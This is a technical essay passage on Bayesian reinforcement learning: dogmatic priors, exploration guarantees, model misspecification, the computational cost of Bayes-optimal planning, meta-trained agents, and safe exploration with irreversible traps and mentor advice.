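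The dogmatic prior puts a weight of 1/(1 + ε) on the environment ν and ε/(1 + ε) on the environment ξ, where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, each observation has the same probability in both environments, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights.

Following π has the same value V in both environments. A departure is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of departing ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 < ε.

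If V is greater than ε, following π is the only optimal choice. The agent never departs from π, so it never tests the prediction that departing is ruinous.

In the two-option example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to a world where trying the unknown option leads to 0 forever. Even if the option would otherwise be certain to give a reward of 10, trying it is worth at most 1 per round, compared with 6 for the known option. A probability just over 0.4 would be enough to keep the agent from trying it. Unlike in Rothschild's case, making the agent more patient wouldn't lead it to explore, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

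The result requires a computable policy whose expected reward stays above ε. Below that level, the agent has little to lose and may depart from the policy. The set of possible worlds must also include some in which departing does lasting harm, and the prior must give those worlds a lot of weight. The result doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the current round, since later punishment can't deter it.

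Under these conditions, performance can be very poor. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random. Its estimate of its own policy's future reward converges to the true value, so it never sees evidence that anything is wrong.

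Leike and Hutter agree that a language with this effect is unnatural, but a test that excludes it is hard to find. One proposed test requires that programs in an ordinary language need only a few extra bits to run in the new one. With ε = 0.001 they need only ten, so the new language passes. A 2010 attempt to define a natural language by how easily different languages simulate one another also failed, because the calculation has no stable solution.

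Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, found that the problem can be worse for agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent treats its own action as evidence. It may believe that departing from its policy is a sign that it lives in a bad world, even if the departure itself does no damage. They prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy the agent's best response. (Fear of the untried can also be useful: *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relies on it for safety.)

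### Is it a mistake to stop early?

A Bayesian can reply that the agent in the two-option example is right to stay with the known option. With a prior of 0.05 and γ = 0.95, staying has a value of 120 and trying the other option has a value of 118.3. The agent may miss a better option, but under this prior the expected loss from trying it is greater than the expected gain.

Learning the best action is not always worthwhile. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes an example in which one arm gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. If the first arm gives 0.99 and there are 100 others, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 always takes the first arm and loses 1 in total over 100 rounds. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 50.

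But one could defend the dogmatic agent the same way, since it also maximizes expected reward under its prior. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which that policy is as close to optimal as desired. Being Bayes-optimal under some prior is therefore no evidence that a policy is good.

Replacing expected reward with Pareto optimality, a standard that needs no prior, does not help either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are allowed. This is because, for any rival policy, some environment gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever from the point where the two differ, and gives the rival 0.

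The Bayesian reply is therefore only as good as the reasons for the prior. Here the agent explores only if its prior is above 0.07. If 5 out of 100 similar options have yielded a reward of 10 in the past, a prior of 0.05 has some support, and the agent has a good reason to stay. If 0.05 is a guess and 0.1 would have been just as reasonable, the agent's behavior depends on that guess, since it would have explored with a prior of 0.1.

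### Ordinary priors in bandits

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior and that Bayesian methods work well with ordinary ones. The best evidence for this is in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015), which studies bandits with Gaussian rewards, a fixed number of rounds n and no discounting. The finite-horizon Gittins strategy computes each arm's index from its posterior and the number of rounds left.

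The index rule is not exactly Bayes-optimal when the last round is fixed. Suppose two rounds are left, one arm has an estimated mean of 0 with a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 1/2. The index rule takes the second arm if its estimated mean is above 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal policy takes it only if that mean is above 0.116.

Lattimore nevertheless proved a regret bound that holds for every possible set of true means. With a flat prior, which favors no value of any mean, regret is at most a constant times

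Σ ( ln n / Δᵢ + Δᵢ ), summing over all arms worse than the best,

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's mean and the best one. The growth with ln n is the best achievable, apart from the constant. In the worst case over all gaps, the bound is within a factor of √(ln n) of the best possible. For two arms, Lattimore proved that the fully Bayes-optimal policy has the same guarantees.

The strategy keeps exploring because an arm's index exceeds its estimated mean by an amount that grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds left. If the horizon is long enough, even an arm that looks bad is worth trying again. With a fixed discount factor, the effective horizon never grows, and Lattimore considers comparable guarantees unlikely.

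Other Gaussian priors with nonzero variances eventually lead to the same rate, but this may take a long time. When rewards have a variance of 1, a prior variance of 0.01 has the same effect as 100 earlier observations at the prior mean. If the prior mean is 0 and the true mean is 1, 100 pulls raise the estimate only to about 0.5. A forecaster would receive this evidence whatever its prior, but a bandit agent gets it only by pulling an arm that it estimates to be bad. Lattimore concludes that favoring one arm over another carries a large penalty, which the Bayesian algorithm cannot avoid.

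These results don't refute Leike and Hutter. In Lattimore's bandits, a long horizon and the certainty of being able to return to any arm protect the agent. Giving every possibility some weight isn't enough, since the dogmatic prior also gives every computable environment a positive weight.

In MDPs, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as possible if the agent considers only ergodic MDPs, where it can always return to any state it has left, and if its effective horizon keeps growing. Leike points out that this fails with a bounded horizon. For example, if the agent believes that trying the unknown option would bring 1,000 rounds of zero reward before it could return, then with γ = 0.95 the delay is practically the same as never returning.

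### Adding exploration

Another response is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The usual standard for this is asymptotic optimality, whose definition doesn't mention the prior. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment the agent considers possible, the gap between its value and the best achievable value from the present situation shrinks to zero over time.

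Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, which means that in some environments its performance never converges to that of the best policy. At some point a Bayesian agent decides that its current policy is good enough and that exploring further would lose more reward than it would gain. Some environments behave just as the agent expects up to that point, then make a much higher reward available. The agent never finds this reward because it has stopped exploring.

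To pass the test, an agent has to keep exploring forever, for an entire effective horizon each time, because a single random action may reveal nothing if the reward lies at the end of a long path. BayesExp, which Lattimore designed in 2013, starts a phase of exploration this long whenever it expects to gain enough information. Its average gap shrinks to zero if the effective horizon grows slowly enough. Leike proves that a version of Thompson sampling is also asymptotically optimal, in that its expected gap shrinks to zero. In this version, the agent follows the best policy for each sampled world for an entire effective horizon before it samples again.

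Thompson sampling can overcome a dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to a world where trying the unknown option is ruinous, 0.05 to one where it gives a reward of 10, and 0.05 to one where it gives no reward but lets the agent go back. The Bayes-optimal agent never tries the option. An agent using Thompson sampling has a 0.05 chance of trying it each time it draws a world, so it takes 20 draws on average to try it.

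The prior still determines how long this takes. If the agent gives the better world a probability of one in a million, it needs a million draws on average, and it acts on each draw for an entire effective horizon. Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how long this can take, and it allows any finite number of mistakes. Even an agent caught in a trap counts as optimal, because all policies are equally good there. To show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, with a loss of reward that shrinks over time.

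Extra exploration can have almost no effect on an agent's expected discounted reward. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) showed that there is always a policy that comes arbitrarily close to optimal while learning everything the agent's data can reveal. In the two-option example with a prior of 0.05, a single try after 100 rounds reveals the truth and lowers the expected discounted reward by only 0.01.

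However, this reflects discounting more than the risk. With the dogmatic prior above, an immediate try lowers the agent's expected reward by 104 out of 120. If the agent plans the try for after round 200 instead, the expected loss, discounted to the start, is only 0.004. But when that round comes, the agent again expects to lose 104, so it will make the try only if a rule overrides its own choice. A designer who adds such a rule is betting that the prior is wrong about the danger.

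### When no hypothesis is true

So far we have assumed that the prior gives the true world some weight. In practice, an agent's set of models often does not include the true world. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) calls such a set misspecified.

If the prior excludes the truth, more data makes the agent more certain but not correct. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the agent's beliefs converge on whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average amount by which the true log-probability of an observation exceeds the one the hypothesis gives. Suppose an arm wins two-thirds of the time, but the agent considers only rates of 0.5 and 0.9. The divergences are 0.057 and 0.201 nats, so repeated pulls make the agent increasingly sure that the rate is 0.5.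 If another arm has a known win rate of 0.6, this evidence eventually leads the agent to abandon the first arm, even though it is better.

When the agent's actions determine what it observes, the closest hypothesis may depend on what the agent does. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) showed that if a Bayesian agent settles on an action, that action must be a best response to the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. It need not be the best action available.

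Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out how Thompson sampling behaves with two actions and two models. One of their examples is a firm choosing between a high and a low price. The table gives two versions of this example with made-up average profits. The high price is best under model H and the low price is best under model L, but neither model is correct.

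| Version | Price | True profit | Model H predicts | Model L predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | Low | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | High | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | Low | 4 | 4 | 7 |

In version 1, charging the price that is best under a model produces evidence for that model. The firm eventually becomes certain of one model, and early luck can decide which. If it settles on model H, it charges the high price and loses 1 per round from then on. In version 2, charging the price that is best under a model produces evidence against that model. High prices yield 5 instead of 8, which supports model L, and low prices yield 4 instead of 7, which supports model H, so the firm switches back and forth forever. In both versions, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

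If one model fits better at both prices, the firm becomes certain of it, which is harmless if that model leads to the right price. Dai and colleagues also find that with many models, under some symmetry conditions, beliefs usually settle on one or a few models instead of moving among all of them.

Misspecification undermines the case for adding exploration, because Leike's proof for Thompson sampling and the guarantee for optimistic information-directed sampling both require the true world to be among the candidates. Regular experiments may not help either. In version 1, suppose the firm believes model H and tries the low price in every tenth round. Each of those rounds favors model L by as much as each of the others favors model H, but the rounds favoring H outnumber them nine to one, so the firm keeps believing model H. A firm that ignored both models and averaged its profits at each price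 would soon find that the low price is better.

Changing how the agent updates its beliefs does not reliably solve the problem. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a case in which Bayes' rule leads to certainty about the wrong state, while another rule still gives the right one some probability. But with different numbers in the same example, Bayes' rule leads to the right state, and the alternative gives it a probability of only 17/24.

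The obvious remedy is to consider more models. AIXI includes every computable world, but no computer can run it, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to exclude the true world. A broader set of models also includes more worlds where departing from the usual policy is ruinous. The designer must decide how much weight to give these worlds, and an agent that avoids those departures will never gather the evidence needed to check the weights.

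## Whether the optimal plan is worth computing

Even an agent with a sound prior has to compute the Bayes-optimal plan before following it. If a simple rule gets almost as much reward, the plan may not be worth computing.

### How hard exact planning is

The number of hyperstates grows too fast for an agent to list them all, and *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) showed that methods that avoid listing them are unlikely to work in general either. The paper studied an agent that always sees the state of the world and knows that the true MDP is one of a short list. For this agent, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest of these. They are at least as hard as the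 NP-complete problems, and most experts believe they are harder.

The proof starts from a guessing game in which a player may ask a limited number of questions before guessing which of several hypotheses is true. The answer to each question is random but always consistent with the truth. Finding the best order of questions is already PSPACE-hard. Chadès and colleagues turn any such game into a planning problem where all the reward comes at the end, so the whole difficulty lies in deciding what to find out.

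In a study of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, four experts each provided a model of how the population would respond to four possible management actions. With only two population states, an exact solver took 107 seconds to plan five steps ahead. An approximate solver needed 19 seconds for a version with 81 states and two models.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) shows that approximating the best achievable value is NP-hard even when the possible worlds are easy to tell apart. The paper assumes that the transition probabilities of any two worlds differ by at least δ for every state and action. Its algorithm plans over complete histories for the first W steps, then infers which world it is in and follows the best policy for that world. With L worlds, S states, A actions and an acceptable loss of ε, W is about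 2 ln(L/ε)/δ², and the running time grows like (SA)^W. For ten worlds, five states, two actions, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, W is about 55, so the bound is around 10⁵⁵ operations. Under a standard conjecture about computation, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

*Bayes-CPACE* (2018) notes that finding the exact optimum over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every problem. Discounting still allows a close approximation, because distant rewards count for little. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that a complete policy can also take exponential space to store, because the best action may depend on the whole history.

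These results all concern the hardest cases. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, measure the difficulty of a particular problem by how long the agent could take to resolve its uncertainty, after which it faces an ordinary MDP. In the two-option example, a single try is enough, so the plan only has to allow for one change of belief. Their exact planner is still intractable, but they also propose a tractable approximation that uses a simplified set of belief states.

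### A bonus in place of a plan

A cheap substitute is to plan on the average model and add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, introduced a rule of this kind called Bayesian Exploration Bonus, or BEB, which was one of BAMCP's rivals. For a fixed number of remaining steps, the agent solves

V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V(s′, φ) ], summing over all next states s′.

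Here n(s, a) is the agent's total count for that state and action, including prior counts, and β sets the size of the bonus. The belief φ is the same on both sides of the equation, so any standard MDP method can solve it.

The bonus replaces the value of future learning, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Kolter and Ng show that one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. For instance, if the counts for two next states go from 3 and 1 to 4 and 1, n is 4 and the total change is 0.1, within the limit of 0.4. Because the agent's beliefs can change only this much, the extra reward it could gain by updating them is also limited. A bonus with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, is always at least as large as that extra reward.

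They prove that with this β and a cap on the counts, BEB's policy is, with high probability, within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a number of steps of the order of SAH⁶/ε², times a logarithmic factor. With five states, two actions, H = 6, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, that number is about 47 million even without the logarithm, so the bound is of little use for a short run.

The β in the proof is also much too large in practice. On the five-state chain used to test BEETLE, the proof requires β = 72, but Kolter and Ng got their best results with β = 2.5. They found that a strong but wrong prior hurts BEB by giving the agent a bad model and shrinking the bonus.

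### A guarantee that Bayes-optimal agents fail

Many exploration algorithms have a different guarantee, called PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best policy for the true MDP on all but a polynomial number of steps. The guarantee holds in every MDP, including ones the agent considers very unlikely.

The Bayes-optimal policy can fail this test. In the two-option example with γ = 0.9, the agent never tries the unknown option. If that option pays 10, the value of the agent's policy stays 40 below the best achievable value forever. An agent that meets the guarantee has to try the option at some point, but doing so in the first round lowers its expected reward under the prior from 60 to 58.6. More computing power would not resolve this conflict between the two standards.

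Kolter and Ng prove that any agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n also fails. Their example has an arm that wins three-quarters of the time and a known arm with a slightly lower expected reward. The bonus eventually becomes too small to make up for bad luck, as with the information bonuses that Kandemir and Çelikok later studied. With probability above 15%, the agent switches to the known arm and never goes back.

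The loss in this example is permanent but small. With BEB's bonus and β = 2.5, the arms in the proof differ by about 0.019 per pull, or 2.5% of the reward. An agent with a bonus of β/√n avoids the failure, but it explores for much longer and gives up reward in the meantime.

### Steering by uncertainty

If an agent adds a bonus to an estimated reward that is itself unreliable, the errors carry over into its plan. *EUBRL* proposes changing the weight on the estimate instead. The agent plans on the average model with the reward

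(1 − p) × r + p × u,

where r is the estimated reward, u measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome of the action, and p is u divided by its largest possible value. Suppose u is 1/√n after n tries, with a maximum of 1. After one try, the agent ignores the estimated reward and considers only the uncertainty. After four tries, the formula gives 0.5r + 0.25, and after 100 it gives 0.9r + 0.01.

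With suitable priors and a suitable scale for u, the agent's regret over T steps is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here adds up, over all steps, how far the value of the agent's current policy falls short of the best possible. Once T exceeds S³A/(1 − γ), the bound grows at the best achievable rate. This takes 5,000 steps with five states, two actions and γ = 0.95, but 400 million with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99. The algorithm also has a nearly optimal PAC-MDP guarantee. It therefore aims for the best policy in the true world, even when the prior doesn't justify the exploration this takes.

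The prior still matters. *EUBRL* includes a proof that if the scale of u is fixed at 1, a confidently wrong prior can keep the agent on the worse arm of a two-armed bandit forever, because the agent starts with too little uncertainty to explore.

The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 steps on two small problems. In Loop, the agent can go around either of two loops, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the highest possible total is 400. In Chain, an agent that knows the true probabilities has an expected total of 3,677. R-MAX treats any action it hasn't tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, and MBIE-EB uses a bonus of β/√n.

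| Rule | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| R-MAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| Thompson sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| MBIE-EB | 3,462 | not reported |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

Without a bonus, the agent apparently settles on the worse loop in most runs, since staying there earns about 200. On Chain, EUBRL closes two-thirds of the gap between planning without a bonus and knowing the true environment. Its lead over MBIE-EB is smaller than its standard error of 16. Kolter and Ng found BEB better than MBIE-EB on the same chain, so the ranking of the bonuses seems to depend on details of the experiment.

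DeepSea, a harder test, is a square grid with its main reward in the far corner. The probability that random exploration reaches that corner falls exponentially with the size of the grid. Most of the methods solved the deterministic version, though Thompson sampling did worse as the grid grew. When transitions and rewards were random, EUBRL needed fewer episodes than the other methods, and a version of it with a more exploratory prior solved every run. These results show that good bonuses can sustain long exploration, but the comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal planner, so it's unclear how much reward a full plan would add.

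### Moving the computation into training

An agent can also do most of the computation before it meets its task. In meta-reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly draws a task from a distribution and lets a neural network act in it for a fixed number of steps. The network has a memory that lasts throughout a task and resets before the next one. After each batch of tasks, the program adjusts the network's weights to increase its total reward per task.

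If the tasks come from the agent's prior, this objective is the expected total reward under the prior, which accounts for reward lost while learning. The network chooses each action from its history, so the best possible network is a Bayes-optimal agent. Nobody has to write down the prior or calculate a posterior. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns about a new task only through its memory. Each decision takes a single pass through the network.

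Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on problems with known solutions. They used ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit, each lasting 20 steps. For each kind of task they trained ten networks whose memory was an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with 256 units for the bandits. The networks trained on bandits earned almost the same reward as the Gittins policy, and one trained on 20 steps still matched it in examples lasting 30 steps.

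Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the information a Bayes-optimal agent needs, such as each arm's wins and losses. A second network learned to translate one into the other, and the translated memories led to similar actions. But translation was often about as accurate for untrained networks, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that training created the match.

In these problems, choosing at random does not do much worse than knowing the better arm. If each arm's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent choosing at random wins an average of 10 of 20 rounds, and one that knows the better arm wins an average of 13.3. The experiment was an early demonstration that training can find the optimum when the agent can already learn the value of exploration from random play.

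### When training discourages exploration

An untrained network can't yet use what it discovers, which can make exploration look worthless. Suppose an agent tries the unknown option in the two-option example and afterwards picks the better option with probability q in each round. Its expected reward in each of those rounds is 0.6 + 5.8q, compared with 6 if it had never tried the unknown option. Exploring therefore increases expected reward only if q is above 0.93, however many rounds remain. Below that threshold, a network gets more reward by sticking with the known option, so it learns to stop exploring and never learns to use what exploration reveals.

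In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested the usual method, RL², on a bandit with 100 pulls. RL² trains one recurrent network on total reward. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms average 0 as a group, but some of them are better than the known arm. In four of five training runs, the network learned to pull only the known arm, for a total reward of 50. When Norman and Clune changed the known arm's reward to 0, the same method did well.

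Their alternative trains one policy to earn as much reward as possible in the next episode and another to collect information that helps the first do so. The program chooses only after training how many episodes to explore before switching to the first policy. In this bandit, where each pull is an episode, it switches after about ten pulls. The table gives average total rewards on the bandit and two navigation problems where visiting an unknown location gives negative reward on average. VariBAD trains a separate network to form beliefs, and HyperX adds bonuses during training.

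| Method | Bandit | Dark rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Clune's method | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Upper confidence bounds | 116.8 | – | – |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |

In the maze, the best possible total is at most 0.64. The exploring policy in Norman and Clune's method optimizes only for the next exploiting episode, so it may miss experiments that are useful only in combination. It also ignores negative rewards, which makes it dangerous where mistakes are irreversible.

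Better beliefs don't solve this problem. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that has to run either forwards or backwards, with each direction equally likely to be correct. It gets an informative reward only after moving more than five units from the start, so the best plan is to run that far one way and turn around if the direction is wrong. An agent given the exact belief at every step still learned nothing useful and scored −3.0. It scored 639 with a bonus during training for reaching new positions, and 824 with a bonus for new combinations of position and belief.

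The second bonus works because the same place can be worth visiting again once the agent knows more. After finding that going forwards is wrong, the agent gets a bonus for exploring behind the start with this new belief. HyperX applies the idea to agents that must also learn their beliefs, and it scored 820 where six earlier methods all scored below zero. Its bonuses fade during training, so the finished agent explores only to gain later reward.

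Long tasks also strain the agent's memory. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that a meta-trained agent with no added incentive to explore beat Thompson sampling on a three-armed bandit. The agent explored only if the same bandit came back often enough and the agent's memory was long enough. A recurrent network must compress its whole history into a fixed amount of memory. A transformer can attend to every earlier step, but doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the computation.

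*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A small network inside the agent updates its own weights at every step of an episode, and the agent stores one summary of each finished episode to consult later. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, the agent covered more new ground from one episode to the next than transformer-based agents. It also succeeded in over half of its attempts at kinds of robotic manipulation it hadn't been trained on. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for tasks this large, so it is unknown how far the agent falls short of it.

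### How large the gap is

In simple bandits, how much an agent loses by not planning depends largely on the horizon. The table shows the share of the Bayes-optimal expected reward that each of three simple rules loses in the two-option example. The second rule adds a bonus of 8/(1 + n) to the unknown option, where n is the number of tries so far.

| Rounds | Average model, no bonus | Average model with bonus | Thompson sampling |
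|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 0% | 0.06% |

When the future is short, not exploring is optimal and simple exploration rules waste reward. When it is long, almost any rule that keeps exploring does well, because finding the better option a few rounds late hardly matters. If the prior is raised from 0.1 to 0.5, never exploring does much worse, losing 25% over 100 rounds, while Thompson sampling loses only 0.3%. In Norman and Clune's bandit, Thompson sampling earned 3.4% less than their trained agent. The gap to the optimum may be larger, since that agent wasn't necessarily optimal.

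The gap can be much larger when useful information lies several steps away or comes from an option that is never the best. In the 264-state maze, BAMCP earned five times as much reward as BEB. In the 100-arm problem with a revealing action, Thompson sampling fails about 50 times before it finds an arm that a planner can identify with one action. But a long path to the reward doesn't by itself require planning over beliefs, since EUBRL solved DeepSea with a good bonus.

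Planning also benefits from a prior that restricts what the world can be like. An agent that knows a mountain overlooks the whole field can plan to climb it before searching for treasure. With a vague prior over many unknowns, the plan is harder to approximate, and a poor approximation can be worse than none. On the chain with 40 unknown probabilities, BEETLE earned 43% less than an agent that planned using the average model with no exploration bonus.

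Uncertainty about the prior also limits how precisely a plan is worth computing. In the two-option example with γ = 0.95, the agent should try the unknown option if its prior is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05. A designer who doesn't know which prior is right gains little from computing the plan more exactly, and may do better by gathering evidence about similar options. Heavy computation is easier to justify when many tasks come from one well-understood distribution, because an agent can be meta-trained once and then used on all of them.

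## Whether an agent can learn of a danger without meeting it

An agent that explores more than is optimal under its prior needs a way to recognize the actions it should never try. It can't find out by trying them, because an agent in a trap can't use what it learns. A safe set solves this problem if the agent can measure safety directly and safety changes smoothly from place to place. In some worlds, though, nothing the agent can safely observe is related to the danger.

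### Heaven or Hell

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest world in which an agent can't learn of a danger without meeting it. The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. They call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

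If Heaven gives a reward of 10 per round, Hell gives 0 and γ = 0.95, an agent that knows which action is which gets a total discounted reward of 200. Any other agent gets 100 on average, assuming the two arrangements are equally likely. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds, in which two actions swap roles, to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of rounds in at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't avoid this, because the expected regret is then 5 per round in both worlds.

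Most research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), which shares three authors with the later *Safe Learning*, points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, is impossible. A less obvious way to make this assumption is to judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its present situation, so that even an agent in Hell counts as successful.

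### Why trying everything is fatal

Even asymptotic optimality, a lenient standard of this kind, is too demanding for a dangerous world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that meets this standard in every computable environment ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

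The assumption here is that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that nothing the agent can do leads to almost maximal reward forever. The agent therefore never does well enough to rule out doing better.

The first step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has endless opportunities to press a button but presses it only five times. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one, except that a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent's observations are the same in both, so it never presses the button a sixth time in the second environment either. Its value there stays below the best achievable value by a fixed amount, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of presses and for any longer course of action that a computer could carry out.

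Suppose the agent keeps returning to a recognizable kind of situation in which some course of action would destroy it with at least some fixed probability. It will take that course repeatedly, so its chance of surviving falls towards zero.

The agent can escape destruction only if situations in which it could destroy itself stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself has probably lost the ability to do much else. They note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm. The term fits a chess program less well, because the program never had such abilities.

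The proof mirrors Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that an imagined heaven makes the agent try everything, rather than an imagined hell keeping it from trying anything new. The theorem doesn't limit how long destruction takes. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out worlds in which a sixth press brings bliss, but the agent needs good grounds for doing so, which have to come from its prior.

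A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. With probability 1/2, a second action never pays; otherwise it pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward per round from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at round 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never pay. Trying it again would then lower the agent's expected reward per round to 0.455 or less, so the agent stops, even if the action would have started paying at round 200.

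Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

### What an answer is worth

The agent could also ask someone who knows. In the irreversible two-option example with γ = 0.95, a truthful answer from a mentor before the agent commits is worth 8, the same as an inspection, so the agent should ask if asking reduces its expected return by less than 8.

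The value of the answer depends on how close the two options are in expected reward. It rises to 48 when the unknown option has a 0.6 chance of yielding 10, where the agent is indifferent between the options, and falls to 12 when the chance is 0.9. In the Heaven or Hell problem with the numbers above, the value is 100.

These figures assume that the mentor is always right. Suppose instead that the mentor gives the correct answer with probability q in either world. With a prior of 0.1, following the advice changes the expected reward by

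(0.1 × q × 80) − (0.9 × (1 − q) × 120) = 116q − 108.

The 80 is the gain from committing to an option that pays 10, and the 120 is the loss from committing to one that pays 0. The advice is worth 6.8 if the mentor is right 99% of the time, 2.2 at 95%, and nothing below about 93%. Good options are rare in this example, so at 90%, half of the mentor's recommendations to commit would be wrong. The agent needs to be more than 60% sure before it commits, so it would not act on them.

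### Learning which actions a mentor would take

To become independent, an agent must ask for help less and less often without becoming less safe. In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with probability greater than some ε in every state. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each specifying a finite MDP and how the advisor behaves in it.

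The agent uses a version of Thompson sampling and keeps each sampled hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action must be safe, so the agent takes it. If the advisor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent lets the advisor decide.

When the agent hands over to the advisor, the advisor's choice is informative because the hypotheses disagree about it. With N hypotheses, the agent starts with only ln N nats of uncertainty, which limits the number of handovers. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise a remote possibility could keep it asking forever. The expected number of handovers is then at most on the order of ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,300, ignoring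 a constant factor.

However, the agent may discard the true hypothesis, which could lead it into a trap. The probability of discarding it is at most η(N − 1), or 9% with these numbers. Lowering the threshold η reduces this risk but requires more handovers. Kosoy chooses η so that the bound on regret grows like the effective horizon to the power 3/4, and the bound on handovers like the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10⁸ rounds, these powers are a million and 100. Both bounds also contain a factor of at least N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

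The advisor may often choose badly among the safe actions, but the agent's average regret relative to the best possible policy still shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In an ordinary bandit, where every action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random would be good enough.

### Transferring an answer to similar states

A short list of finite MDPs is a poor model of the real world, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, and their agent starts with no knowledge of the transitions or rewards. The agent never sees its rewards and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what action they would take in the current state.

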